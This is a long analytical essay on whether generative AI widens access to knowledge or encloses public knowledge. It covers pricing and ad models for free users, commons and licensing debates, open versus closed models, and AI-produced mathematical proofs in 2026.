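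A student whose classmates all use ChatGPT might want $98 for a month without AI mainly as compensation for falling behind, in which case part of the "surplus" would disappear if the whole class stopped. People can also misjudge what they would miss. When the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, many used it less afterwards, and they wanted somewhat less money to stay away again.

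The $97 billion covers everything people do with generative AI, including writing code and making pictures, and excludes any losses to websites such as Merriam-Webster's. It is decent evidence that users value these tools highly, but it gives little indication of how much of that value comes from wider access to knowledge.

### What access costs the user

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million subscriptions at the start of December 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. That is about one subscription for every twelve users. Some of those are business subscriptions, so the share of users who pay out of their own pocket is lower.

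The other eleven get a limited product. Free plans typically cap the use of the better models, then switch the user to a smaller one or make them wait. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, free users got ten messages every five hours before being switched to a smaller model. Companies change these limits often, and free users have no contract that would prevent it.

Paid plans run from a few dollars a month to the $200 or so that Hedoin reports. OpenAI's cheapest, Go, launched in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees (less than $5) a month, and cost $8 in the United States when it went worldwide in January 2026. A $20 plan costs $240 a year, which is small compared with a London lawyer's bill but almost a quarter of the average income in a country where people earn $1,000 a year. Most of the people the access argument is about would therefore be using the free plan.

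Users of free plans give their attention and data in exchange for access. ChatGPT already shows them advertisements, and OpenAI is planning new ad formats for its search, according to Webrazzi's *OpenAI açkladı* (2026), a Turkish report from November. OpenAI may also train on consumers' messages unless they opt out. Vincent and Pham doubt that free users' data is worth much and think these users are probably getting the better deal for now.

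### When a company shows an ad

How many ads an AI company shows its free users depends on what it stands to lose by showing them. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) model this as a repeated choice in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*. Each time a free user asks a question, the company decides whether to attach an ad to the answer. The user then reads the answer or goes elsewhere, perhaps to a rival assistant.

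The choice affects later visits. Reading ad-free answers builds up good experience, and a user who has had enough of it subscribes. Reading answers with ads builds up irritation, which makes the user more likely to leave for good, though it can also push some people to subscribe to get rid of the ads. The company should show an ad only when

*R* × *P* ≥ *β* × (*W*<sub>no ad</sub> − *W*<sub>ad</sub>)

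Here *R* is what the ad earns if the user reads the answer, and *P* is the probability that they do. *W* is the company's expected future income from this user, which depends on whether the answer had an ad and accounts for the chance that the user leaves. *β* is a number below 1 that discounts future income. The cost of computing the answer drops out because it is the same with or without the ad.

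Suppose an ad on a question about the height of Mount Fuji would earn 4 cents if the user reads the answer, and there is a 90% chance of that. The ad is worth 3.6 cents. If showing it lowers the user's expected future value from $2.00 to $1.95, and *β* is 0.95, the ad costs the company 4.75 cents, so the company leaves it out. An ad on a question about mortgages might earn 50 cents. That ad is worth 45 cents for the same loss, so the company shows it.

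Ads should therefore go to profitable questions and tolerant users. Competition makes ads rarer, because users who can easily leave bring in less ad revenue and take more effort to keep. Zhang and colleagues also simulated 500 users over 20 rounds and found that the best policy mixed ads with ad-free answers. A company that always showed ads earned more at first but ended up with fewer users and subscribers, and switching to ad-free answers later did not make up the loss. A company that never showed ads gained the most subscribers but had the highest initial cost.

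This is good news for people who might subscribe. For someone who never will, perhaps because $20 is a week's wages, the right-hand side of the inequality includes only the risk that they leave. If they have no better alternative, that risk is close to zero, and the company should show an ad whenever it would earn money. Zhang and colleagues don't draw this conclusion about income, but their setup implies that the people for whom free access matters most would probably see the most ads.

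The model's users are simulated, though, and it leaves out message limits and weaker AI models for free users, which are the main differences between free and paid plans. Its subscribers never see ads, whereas Go subscribers do. OpenAI also expanded advertising to dozens of countries in a year when its rivals were getting stronger. The result on competition would not by itself suggest this, though the ads may simply have become more profitable.

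### Whether free access is good enough

The most serious objection to the access case is that free access is subsidized and the best models go to those who pay. The first part is clearly true. Advertising earns ChatGPT about $1 a year per weekly user, while subscriptions would bring in about $20 a year per weekly user if subscribers paid an average of $20 a month. Subscribers and investors are therefore paying for everyone else, and companies could withdraw that support.

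The free version is also worse than the paid one, and this is largely how the subsidy works, because few people would pay if the two were equally good. Faisal reports that OpenAI is giving Dots, its new always-on agent, to paying users. The same thing happens with each new release, so people on the free plan can expect to stay behind.

Defenders reply that lacking the best models matters less each year, because the price of any given level of ability keeps falling. Stanford's AI Index tracked the cheapest model that could match the original ChatGPT's model on a broad test of academic knowledge. The price of processing a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, fell from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. In March 2023, only people paying $20 a month could use GPT-4 in ChatGPT, but in May 2024 OpenAI gave free users limited access to GPT-4o, a better model.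 Open-weight models also help keep prices down, since a company can't charge much for what people can run elsewhere.

This is a strong reply for most of the uses in this section. The rules on tenancy deposits don't get harder as models improve, so once a free model can explain them well, a better one adds little. The same goes for a hazard ratio or a training plan. Falling prices also make the subsidy smaller and easier for a company to maintain.

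The case for wider access is weaker where users compete with each other. If a tenant has a free assistant and the landlord has one that can spend an hour going through past decisions, the tenant is better informed than before but may still be more likely to lose. Using the best models may not get cheaper either, because an agent that works on a problem for hours uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers once, so a user's bill can rise even as the price of each token drops. The access case is therefore strongest for settled knowledge that somebody has already written down, which is also the kind that assistants take most directly from their sources.

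## The case that AI companies enclose public knowledge and sell it back

Critics who describe AI as enclosure say that AI companies gathered writing that the public had made and could use freely, built products from it that only the companies control, and now ask the public for money, attention or data in return for access. An assistant can explain the rules on tenancy deposits, for example, because somebody wrote them down where a crawler could find them. Such critics can agree that the tenant who gets this explanation is better off today. They object to who controls the supply of answers and worry about what the companies might do with it later.

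### From data banks to chatbots

The worry that knowledge will become a product predates the web. In *The Postmodern Condition*, a report for Quebec's council of universities, the French philosopher Lyotard (1979) suggested that computers would separate knowledge from the people who know it. Once knowledge sat in data banks, he thought, its suppliers and users would treat it like any other commodity, "produced in order to be sold". He imagined IBM launching satellites full of data and asked who would have access to them and who would decide which data to forbid. He also imagined knowledge circulating like money, with some used for daily life and the rest reserved for people who make decisions. The gap between a free chatbot and an agent that works for hours is a little like that division. Lyotard offered all this as a working hypothesis, and part of it turned out wrong, since volunteers have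 written Wikipedia and much of the software that runs the internet and give both away.

Legal scholars did most to bring the word "enclosure" into the debate. Boyle (2003), in *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain*, compared the growth of intellectual property with the fencing of England's common fields. In the first enclosure, landowners took private control of fields and pastures that villagers had shared. In the second, legislatures and courts extended patents and similar rights to things that had once seemed beyond ownership, such as human genes, business methods and collections of facts. Boyle argued that sheep can overgraze a pasture but using an idea doesn't deplete it, so preventing overuse can't justify fencing ideas. The remaining defense is that people won't create without payment, and Boyle pointed to free software as a sign that they often do.

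Ideas are also harder to fence than land, but a new technology can let people capture something that was previously out of anyone's control, as happened with the deep seas and the radio spectrum. *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (Hess and Ostrom, 2007) describes this process and counts enclosure among the typical threats to a knowledge commons, along with pollution and a failure to sustain it. Language models fit this account fairly well, because before them nobody could make a digest of the whole public web and charge for it.

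In *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023), Huang and Siddarth applied the idea to generative AI within months of ChatGPT's release. They used "digital commons" to mean the information that people share online and the infrastructure underneath it, such as open-source software and Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages. AI developers used both, and OpenAI also relied partly on Reddit users' votes on links to choose the pages for one training set. Huang and Siddarth argued that much of a model's value comes from the commons, while most of the profit may go to the model's owner, who has no process for returning any of it.

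They also conceded points that later critics sometimes leave out. Users would probably gain a good deal, open-source models might keep power from concentrating, and most training was likely fair use. They doubted that stricter copyright was the answer, partly because it could favor companies that already own a lot of data. Boyle had blamed expanding intellectual property for the second enclosure, so it is awkward for critics to call for more of it to stop enclosure by AI companies.

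### The argument step by step

The enclosure case rests on four premises.

1. The input was shared. Companies trained their models on text that people had made available to everyone.
2. The output is excludable. A company can refuse its assistant to anyone who hasn't paid or accepted its terms.
3. The owner can change the price or the terms at any time.
4. The people who made the input have no say in those decisions.

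If all of these hold, a few companies control something that a very large number of people built. They don't hold equally well.

### Where the text came from

"Shared" covers several kinds of text. Wikipedia articles and Stack Overflow answers are commons in the full sense, because volunteers wrote them under licenses that let anyone copy them. Huang and Siddarth's definition is much broader and includes Reddit threads and The Guardian's website. Reddit sells access to its users' comments, and The Guardian owns its articles and has licensed them to OpenAI. Anyone can read those pages, but no community manages them as its own. Some training text was never free. Meta trained its Llama models partly on a pirated collection of books and papers, and the obvious complaint there is infringement, which many of the lawsuits allege.

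Defenders of AI reply that copying takes nothing away, even from Wikipedia. Villagers could no longer graze cows on common land once it was enclosed, but anyone can still download all of Wikipedia and train another model on it. This reply seems right for knowledge already published under an open license, since a reader who dislikes an assistant's price can read the original page instead.

The reply doesn't apply to text that nobody has written yet. Public knowledge goes out of date unless volunteers keep adding to it. Huang and Siddarth feared that people would use AI instead of the sites it learned from, and so stop contributing to them. The number of new questions on Stack Overflow has since collapsed.

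### Quasi-enclosure

Vincent and Pham built a small model of what happens to new contributions. It has four quantities and no equations.

- *E*, contribution energy, is the effort people put into knowledge work, such as fixing a bug or writing an article. It can grow or run down.
- *D* is the dataset of records that this effort leaves behind. Some of it, such as English grammar, hardly changes, and some needs constant renewal.
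- *M* is the quality of the models that companies train on *D*.
- *C*, the commons score, is the percentage of the records that end up in the commons.

People's effort produces data, companies train models on it, and the models change how much effort people make next. Two equally good assistants could affect their users the same way today even if one sends its records to a public archive and the other to a company's server. The difference would matter later, because rivals could train on the records and researchers could check them only if they were in the public archive. Vincent and Pham combine high and low values of *E* and *C* into four extreme outcomes.

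| | Low *C*: records go to companies | High *C*: records go to the public |
|---|---|---|
| **High *E*** | Everyone can do more, but private organizations control the data | Everyone can do more, and the results pile up as public goods |
| **Low *E*** | Skills waste away, and AI depends on small groups of paid labelers | People lose skills, and the commons sputters on |

They think the present looks most like high *E* and low *C*. In 2015 a programmer with a strange error might have asked about it on Stack Overflow, where the answer stayed on a public page in an archive that anyone could download. In 2026 the same programmer can give the error to a coding agent, which reads the files, tries fixes and runs the tests until they pass. The record of that session contains more than a forum answer would, including the failed attempts and some evidence that the last one worked. It goes to the AI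 company, which may train on it unless the programmer has opted out. This helps to explain why models have kept improving while the public sites that supplied their training data have declined, a fact that is awkward for critics of AI.

A made-up example shows how effort can rise while public contributions fall. Suppose programmers used to solve 100 problems a day and posted 20 of the solutions publicly, so that *C* was 20%. With agents they solve 300 and post 5, so *C* falls below 2% and the public archive grows at a quarter of its old rate. Of the 295 solutions that now stay private, only 15 would once have been public. Programmers would have kept another 80 to themselves and wouldn't have solved the other 200. People can therefore see the change as a loss to the commons or a gain in knowledge, depending on whether they focus on the 15 or the 200.

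Vincent and Pham call this a "quasi-enclosure", a term they take from the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen. Outsiders can't get at the sessions that companies store, but the enclosure is incomplete because users often have copies of their own sessions, and because companies sell what they learn from everyone's sessions back to the public cheaply. For example, one programmer's fix may improve the next model, which then fixes the same bug for a stranger.

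AI assistants are subsidized club goods, meaning that companies can exclude people from using them, so the companies can withdraw subsidized access whenever they choose. In Vincent and Pham's most extreme example, a company whose models have become good enough drops its $200-a-month plan and sells only $100,000-a-month packages to managers who want to replace their workers. A lab could also delete its models overnight, perhaps for safety reasons or because a plaintiff had asked a court to order it.

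The weakest part of the model is its estimate of *E*. Vincent and Pham infer that effort may be rising because people are releasing products they built with AI tools, without Stack Overflow. That is an impression, and agents may be supplying much of the extra effort while people supply less. In that case, the present would be closer to low *E* than it looks, and cheap access to good models would hide the decline.

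### What a company can withhold

A company can shut someone out of its assistant, but it has much less control over the answers it has already given, which users can post, print or read to a neighbor. Companies do try to prevent one kind of reuse. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid people to use its models' output to develop competing models. Critics object that OpenAI trained on other people's writing without asking, and they have a point, though the rule is difficult to enforce.

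Open-weight models are a bigger problem for the claim that the output is excludable, because nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it. These models trail the best closed ones, and estimates of the gap depend on the test. *Open-weight models*, a tracking page by the research group Epoch AI, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its overall index, and at six to seven months for hacking skills as of October. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private tests. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

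The lag also matters less than it did. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a sensation in January 2025. By August 2026 they judged two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the same coding and agent tasks as the leading closed models. The premise that companies can withhold the output is weakest for settled public knowledge, because an older model is good enough for it. This is the knowledge people mean when they say that AI is selling their own knowledge back to them. The premise is stronger for the newest abilities, which depend more on the private sessions that Vincent and Pham describe.

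But most people don't use the open models. ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors* reports on a study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which found that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. Those shares imply that customers paid about six times as much per unit of usage for closed models. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they pick, and MIT Sloan notes that it handles only about 1% of spending on running AI models. The data cover May to September 2025, before the open models that impressed Cloutier and colleagues came out.

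Price seems to explain little of the difference in use. *State of AI* (2026), a larger study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that a model priced 10% lower had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, and concluded that closed providers keep their pricing power for important work. The study compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so it doesn't show what would happen if one company doubled its prices. It does suggest that many customers would accept a moderate increase without switching.

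Open-weight models are also a limited check on enclosure because a company that releases a model's parameters doesn't usually release the training data. The public benefits from the data without getting access to it. Future releases are voluntary, so Z.ai, which makes GLM, could decide next year not to release its best model.

### Rival providers in late 2026

An owner who can change the price at will has less power if customers can leave. On some measures, ChatGPT has lost considerable market share to rivals. Fortune (2026) reported data from Apptopia showing that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Elon Musk's Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%. In June, TechRadar ran a similar story, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026).

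Autumn estimates of ChatGPT's lead differ widely. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives ChatGPT 56.6% of web visits to the seven largest chatbots in October, with 24.7% for Gemini and 11.7% for Anthropic's Claude. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports a September estimate that combines website and app sessions across six chatbots and puts every rival below 10%. Both estimates draw on Similarweb data. The difference is probably mostly due to phone use, since Momentic's figure leaves out apps. Neither estimate counts people who read Gemini's answers on Google's results pages, so both understate Google's position.

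The market is concentrated by either count. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. In Momentic's figures, the squared shares of the top three firms alone add up to about 3,950, and US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Concentration is less worrying when the leaders keep changing and customers can switch easily. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied developers who buy access to models through OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. They found that prices were falling, the leading models and their makers changed often, and open models cost 90% less than closed ones of equal ability. A developer can often switch models with a small change to a program. An ordinary user can open another chatbot just as quickly,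 but leaves behind saved chats and whatever the old assistant had stored about them.

Competition should therefore stop any one company from charging a great deal for what an older open model can do. It offers less protection if several companies cut their free plans at once, as they probably would if investors lost patience with AI. Open models would still limit the price, but users who couldn't afford even that would have no alternative.

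Competition between providers also does nothing for the people who wrote the sources. Providers all train on much the same public text, and when they cut prices, the savings go to users.

### Free to read and free to train

The premise that contributors have no say is the hardest to answer. Hess and Ostrom write that in a lasting commons, the people affected by the rules can usually help change them. Wikipedia's editors can help change Wikipedia's rules, but not the rules for a model trained on it. When Stack Overflow agreed in May 2024 to supply its content to OpenAI, some users tried to delete or overwrite their own answers in protest. Moderators restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. The site was within its rights, because contributors had given it a permanent license when they posted.

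The standard reply is that people who choose an open license have already agreed to reuse by anyone for any purpose. Research papers are a good test of this argument. Open-access papers are free for anyone to read online, and most carry a license from the nonprofit Creative Commons. The most common is CC BY, which lets anyone copy, adapt and build on the work, even commercially, if they credit the author. A stricter version, CC BY-NC, excludes commercial use.

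Stephanie Decker, a professor of strategy at Birmingham Business School, asked in a 2025 guest post, *The Open Access – AI Conundrum*, whether "free to read" also means "free to train". She accepted that open-access licenses clearly allow machine learning, but argued that researchers chose them to reach human readers and that policymakers had imagined smaller beneficiaries. In 2012 the European Commission wanted small companies and unaffiliated researchers to have cheap access to publicly funded work. When British funding bodies consulted on open access in 2024, they didn't discuss AI.

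In the comments below the post, one reader, who dislikes generative AI and doesn't use it, argued that the public had already paid the researchers, so the results should be free for everyone, and that putting up with unwelcome uses was "part of the OA bargain". Decker answered that the public doesn't really pay her, because foreign students' fees support much of British higher education. That may be true, but the license terms are the same whoever paid her salary. Another reader pointed to early reports of AI systems finding treatments in the biomedical literature that people had missed, which is the sort of benefit open access was supposed to bring.

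The bargain was less voluntary than this reply implies. Since 2022 the main British research funder has generally required CC BY for the articles it funds, so many authors couldn't choose their license. The stricter license may not protect them either, because Creative Commons licenses don't apply where copyright law already permits a use. If American courts decide that training is fair use, an AI company won't need the license and can ignore both its ban on commercial use and its requirement to give credit. European Union law lets copyright holders opt out of commercial text mining, but many researchers have signed their copyright over to a publisher.

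Decker's argument is stronger on credit, which is the only thing CC BY requires in return. Researchers build careers on citations. A model trained on a thousand papers can state a finding without naming any of them, and if a later author cites the AI's answer, the original paper loses the citation. She calls this "citation laundering". Grounding has reduced the problem for papers that an assistant fetches, and Decker noted improvements in early 2025, but it doesn't help with what a model learned in training.

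Keeping papers behind a paywall would not have given researchers more control. Decker found at least half of her articles in the pirated collection that Meta used. A commenter added that when publishers license paywalled papers to AI companies, they don't consult the author, who may get nothing. An author who suspects that a company has broken a license usually can't prove how much of the paper it used or afford to sue.

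## Does AI only pass knowledge on, or also create it?

Critics who describe AI as enclosure generally assume that the companies are selling what other people wrote. If AI also produces new knowledge, then part of what the companies sell is their own, and the complaint doesn't cover that part. The best-known argument that models mainly pass knowledge on appeared in early 2025. The mathematics that AI produced in the autumn of 2026 is the hardest test of that argument so far.

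### Models as summaries

In *Science*, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued that people are wrong to picture a large model as an intelligent agent. They compared large models with print and internet search, and also with markets, bureaucracies and elections, which condense what many people know or want into something that others can act on.

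Prices are their clearest example, taken from the economist Friedrich Hayek. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and factories use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. The price summarizes thousands of facts about mines, ships and customers. The summary is "lossy", meaning that it leaves out information that nobody can recover from it, so a factory owner can't tell from the price why it rose. A price may also omit something important, such as the damage from carbon emissions, unless a government adds a tax.

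Someone who asks a language model for a cover letter draws on thousands of earlier applicants' letters without seeing any of them, roughly as a buyer who looks at a price draws on information about trades they never saw. Shalizi's *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) explains how this works for a request that appears nowhere in the training text. The model treats the request as similar to some passages in that text and continues it much as those passages continued. This grouping makes a sensible reply possible, but it also discards distinctions, sometimes ones that matter.

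In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) predict that AI models will do worst on questions about small groups of people and on anything novel, and that users may get no warning when this happens. Engineers train statistical models to do well on average, so the models give up accuracy in rare situations to gain accuracy in common ones.

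Gopnik, who studies how children learn, gives another reason for doubt. Children drop things, poke them and revise their expectations about what will happen next. Models learn from text about the world, so they are badly placed to work out how something new behaves, as Farrell explains in a post excerpted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025). Gopnik and two colleagues, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which is associated with compasses, and a teapot with a round base. Children aged three to seven usually picked the teapot, and the models of 2023 did so less often.

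Farrell and colleagues conclude that imitation would be pointless without innovation. If every baker copies the others and nobody experiments, copying only preserves the original recipe, faults included. On this view, models copy extremely well, but people still have to do the experimenting. Shalizi makes the same point with a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun. Intelligence belongs to a living person and dies with them, while intellect is the stock of methods and conventions that a community hands down, such as the alphabet. Shalizi thinks models offer plenty of intellect but no creative intelligence, and that fearing they will become uncontrollable minds makes about as much sense as fearing a card catalogue.

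This is a theory about power as well as ability. Farrell and Shalizi describe how nineteenth-century Chicago merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so buyers could trade it without inspecting every load. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers, then mixed in just enough good grain to lift a poor batch into a better grade. The farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how. An AI answer can do something similar to the author of a careful web page, because a reader who sees only the combined text can't tell whose work made it good.

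Farrell and colleagues see a lasting conflict of interest between producers and distributors of information. Writers and publishers need each other, but publishers profit from getting writing cheaply, while writers profit from getting it distributed cheaply. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to sharpen this conflict, since a few owners can process nearly all the available writing at once. Their argument treats AI companies as distributors, but a company whose models make discoveries is also a producer.

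### Transmitting, recombining and discovering

An AI system can do three things with what people have written, and evidence of one is easy to mistake for evidence of another.

AI passes knowledge on when it gives the user something that a source already contains. We can test for this by looking for an earlier source with the same content. That takes seconds for Perplexity's definition of "plagiarize", but harder cases need a specialist. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that a model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the archive of those problems, pointed out within days that the model had found solutions already in print. Finding them was still useful, since the archive had listed the problems as open, but it was an achievement in literature search.

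A system recombines when each part of its result has a source, no source contains the combination, and someone with all the sources side by side could reach the result with modest effort. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago, noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less thick, while others reported unusually thick blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. The two groups of researchers weren't citing each other. Swanson suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, and a later trial gave the idea some support. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be good at this kind of recombination.

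A result must pass a stricter test to count as a discovery. People who knew the relevant sources must have tried and failed to get it, or believed the opposite, and a check that doesn't depend on those sources must confirm it. Being built from known parts doesn't rule a result out, because a human mathematician's proof also consists largely of known steps in a new order. The difference between recombining and discovering is one of degree, and experts' failed attempts are a fairly good measure of it.

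Old unsolved problems in mathematics are a good test of whether AI can create knowledge. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom, who had exposed the earlier mistake, was among the nine mathematicians who verified the disproof. OpenAI found the result while evaluating an unreleased model, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and mathematicians have since built on it. By autumn, such results were arriving faster than anyone could read them.

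### Three proofs from autumn 2026

Waves can focus, as sound does under a dome. In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge conjectured that very strong focusing must be brief, so a wave is usually much less concentrated than at its peak. Three mathematicians proved this local smoothing conjecture in two dimensions in 2019, but it remained unproved in higher dimensions.

OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension on October 18, 2026, and the next day produced a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. According to Yang (2026) in the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, the key was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. People had proposed the conjecture and explained why it mattered. They had also shown that it implies two other famous statements, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which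 concerns how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. The new proof therefore settled all three.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture has a clearer record of who did what. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. Earlier researchers had shown that if a quantum computer takes *T* looks, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits of the data, with degree at most 2*T* and values between 0 and 1. An ordinary computer could estimate that probability with few looks if a few bits always mattered much more than the rest.

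PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example with four bits, each 0 or 1:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*<sub>4</sub> + 0.2*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.1*x*<sub>3</sub>

The influence of a bit is the change in *f* when the bit flips, squared and then averaged over all inputs. Flipping *x*<sub>4</sub> always changes *f* by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping *x*<sub>3</sub> changes *f* by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping *x*<sub>1</sub> matters only when *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. An ordinary computer should therefore read *x*<sub>4</sub> first. The conjecture is that at least one bit always has an influence no smaller than a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the variance of the polynomial and *d* is its degree, however many bits there are. If this is true, the ordinary computer can read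 that bit, simplify the polynomial and repeat until what remains hardly varies.

Aaronson and Ambainis had worked out this consequence, but they couldn't prove the conjecture. Physical Superintelligence (PSI), the startup that announced the proof on November 6, ran its own research system on a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day. The proof builds on published ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) credit the discovery to David Turturean of PSI, using the system and the model. They have linked each of the proof's four main steps to the existing literature.

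The ingredients were public, which sounds like recombination, but these same experts had published a proof of a special case only in August, and they told PSI that the AI's proof joins its parts "in a rather magical way". Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that some researchers had built their whole programs around the problem, and he thinks people would very likely have solved it given some more years. If he is right, the AI was faster than the experts on this problem, but that doesn't make it a different kind of thinker. The proof passes the test for discovery either way.

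The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is the most famous of the three. It concerns the prime numbers, which thin out at a predictable rate. A standard formula estimates 78,628 primes below one million, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which is 1,000 for one million. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, made with Claude, of a more general version.

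The proof draws on work that Sergei Stepanov did in the late 1960s on a simpler relative of the problem. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each of them. If a polynomial of degree 100 has a tenfold zero at every solution, there can be at most ten solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero, so the new proof builds a substitute from automorphic forms, a class of highly symmetric functions. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified setting and directed Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Near the end, Claude did much of the work in areas that Alpöge hadn't mastered.

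*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a private company's proof that exists only as about 17 million lines of Lean code. One number theorist saw most of the last 50 years of his field in the argument. The next day, the Lean community and the volunteers behind Mathlib, a free shared library of formal mathematics, confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Mathlib is a knowledge commons, and it supplied the exact statement against which everyone could check the company's proof.

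### What is left of the argument

Defenders of the cultural-technology view can accept all three proofs and still argue that the results built on public literature, came in areas where a computer can check the answer, and have little to do with how most people use AI.

The point about literature is true, but it doesn't show that AI creates no knowledge, since every mathematician builds on published work. It matters more for credit. After one of OpenAI's results in 2026, the mathematician Melanie Wood told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the proof contained uncredited ideas very similar to published ones. She said that for a person who knew the earlier work, this would be professional malpractice. Her objection is similar to Decker's complaint about lost citations.

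Some AI results are also hard to describe as summaries. In October, OpenAI's models proved that the exponential time hypothesis, a statement about the difficulty of a standard logic puzzle, is false. Computer scientists had long believed it, and hundreds of papers assumed it. In November, OpenAI settled how the number of steps needed to multiply two large tables of numbers grows with their size. School arithmetic takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps for tables with *n* rows and columns, and the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it would be 2. In both cases, a faithful summary of the literature would have repeated the experts' mistaken opinion.

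The strongest point in the reply is that the answers can be checked, which explains how Farrell and Shalizi's prediction could be right about single answers and still miss these results. Suppose a model has a 1 in 5,000 chance of proving a hard theorem on each attempt. It is nearly always wrong, as they would expect for something novel. But if it makes 10,000 independent attempts, there is about an 86% chance that at least one succeeds, and Lean can identify it. Lean also gives the model something outside its training text to test ideas against, which Gopnik thought models lacked. The tenant who asks an assistant whether to accept the landlord's offer gets one answer and has no comparable way to check it.

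In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They also call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. If they are right about the gap, claims that AI makes discoveries should be strong in mathematics and software, and weaker in history or social policy, where nobody can quickly tell a new insight from a plausible mistake. Much of science lies in between, because an experiment can check a proposed drug but may take years.

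The verifiable side may still be very large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to anything with a definite test. Models can also help where no formal checker exists. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it and reported them. A gap in ordinary mathematical prose is easier to verify than advice about a landlord, but Lean can't check that prose directly.

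In ordinary use, a ChatGPT subscriber paying $20 a month still gets overwhelmingly existing knowledge, passed on or lightly recombined. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) counts nearly 8.4 million ChatGPT messages a week on advanced science and mathematics at the end of 2025. Chatterji and colleagues had counted about 18 billion messages of all kinds a week that July, so fewer than one in 2,000 were advanced, and most of those were surely explanations or calculations. But the value of a discovery doesn't depend on how many messages went into it, because everyone can use a published theorem.

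Farrell and colleagues therefore describe everyday assistants well, but they were wrong about how far models were from making discoveries. Their article said in early 2025 that artificial systems with such abilities were possible in principle but very far off, and the Riemann hypothesis was settled about 20 months later.

### Proved but not yet understood

The new results may also not count as knowledge because hardly anyone can interpret them yet. Seventeen million lines of Lean are close to pure information in David and Foray's sense. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which may take years.

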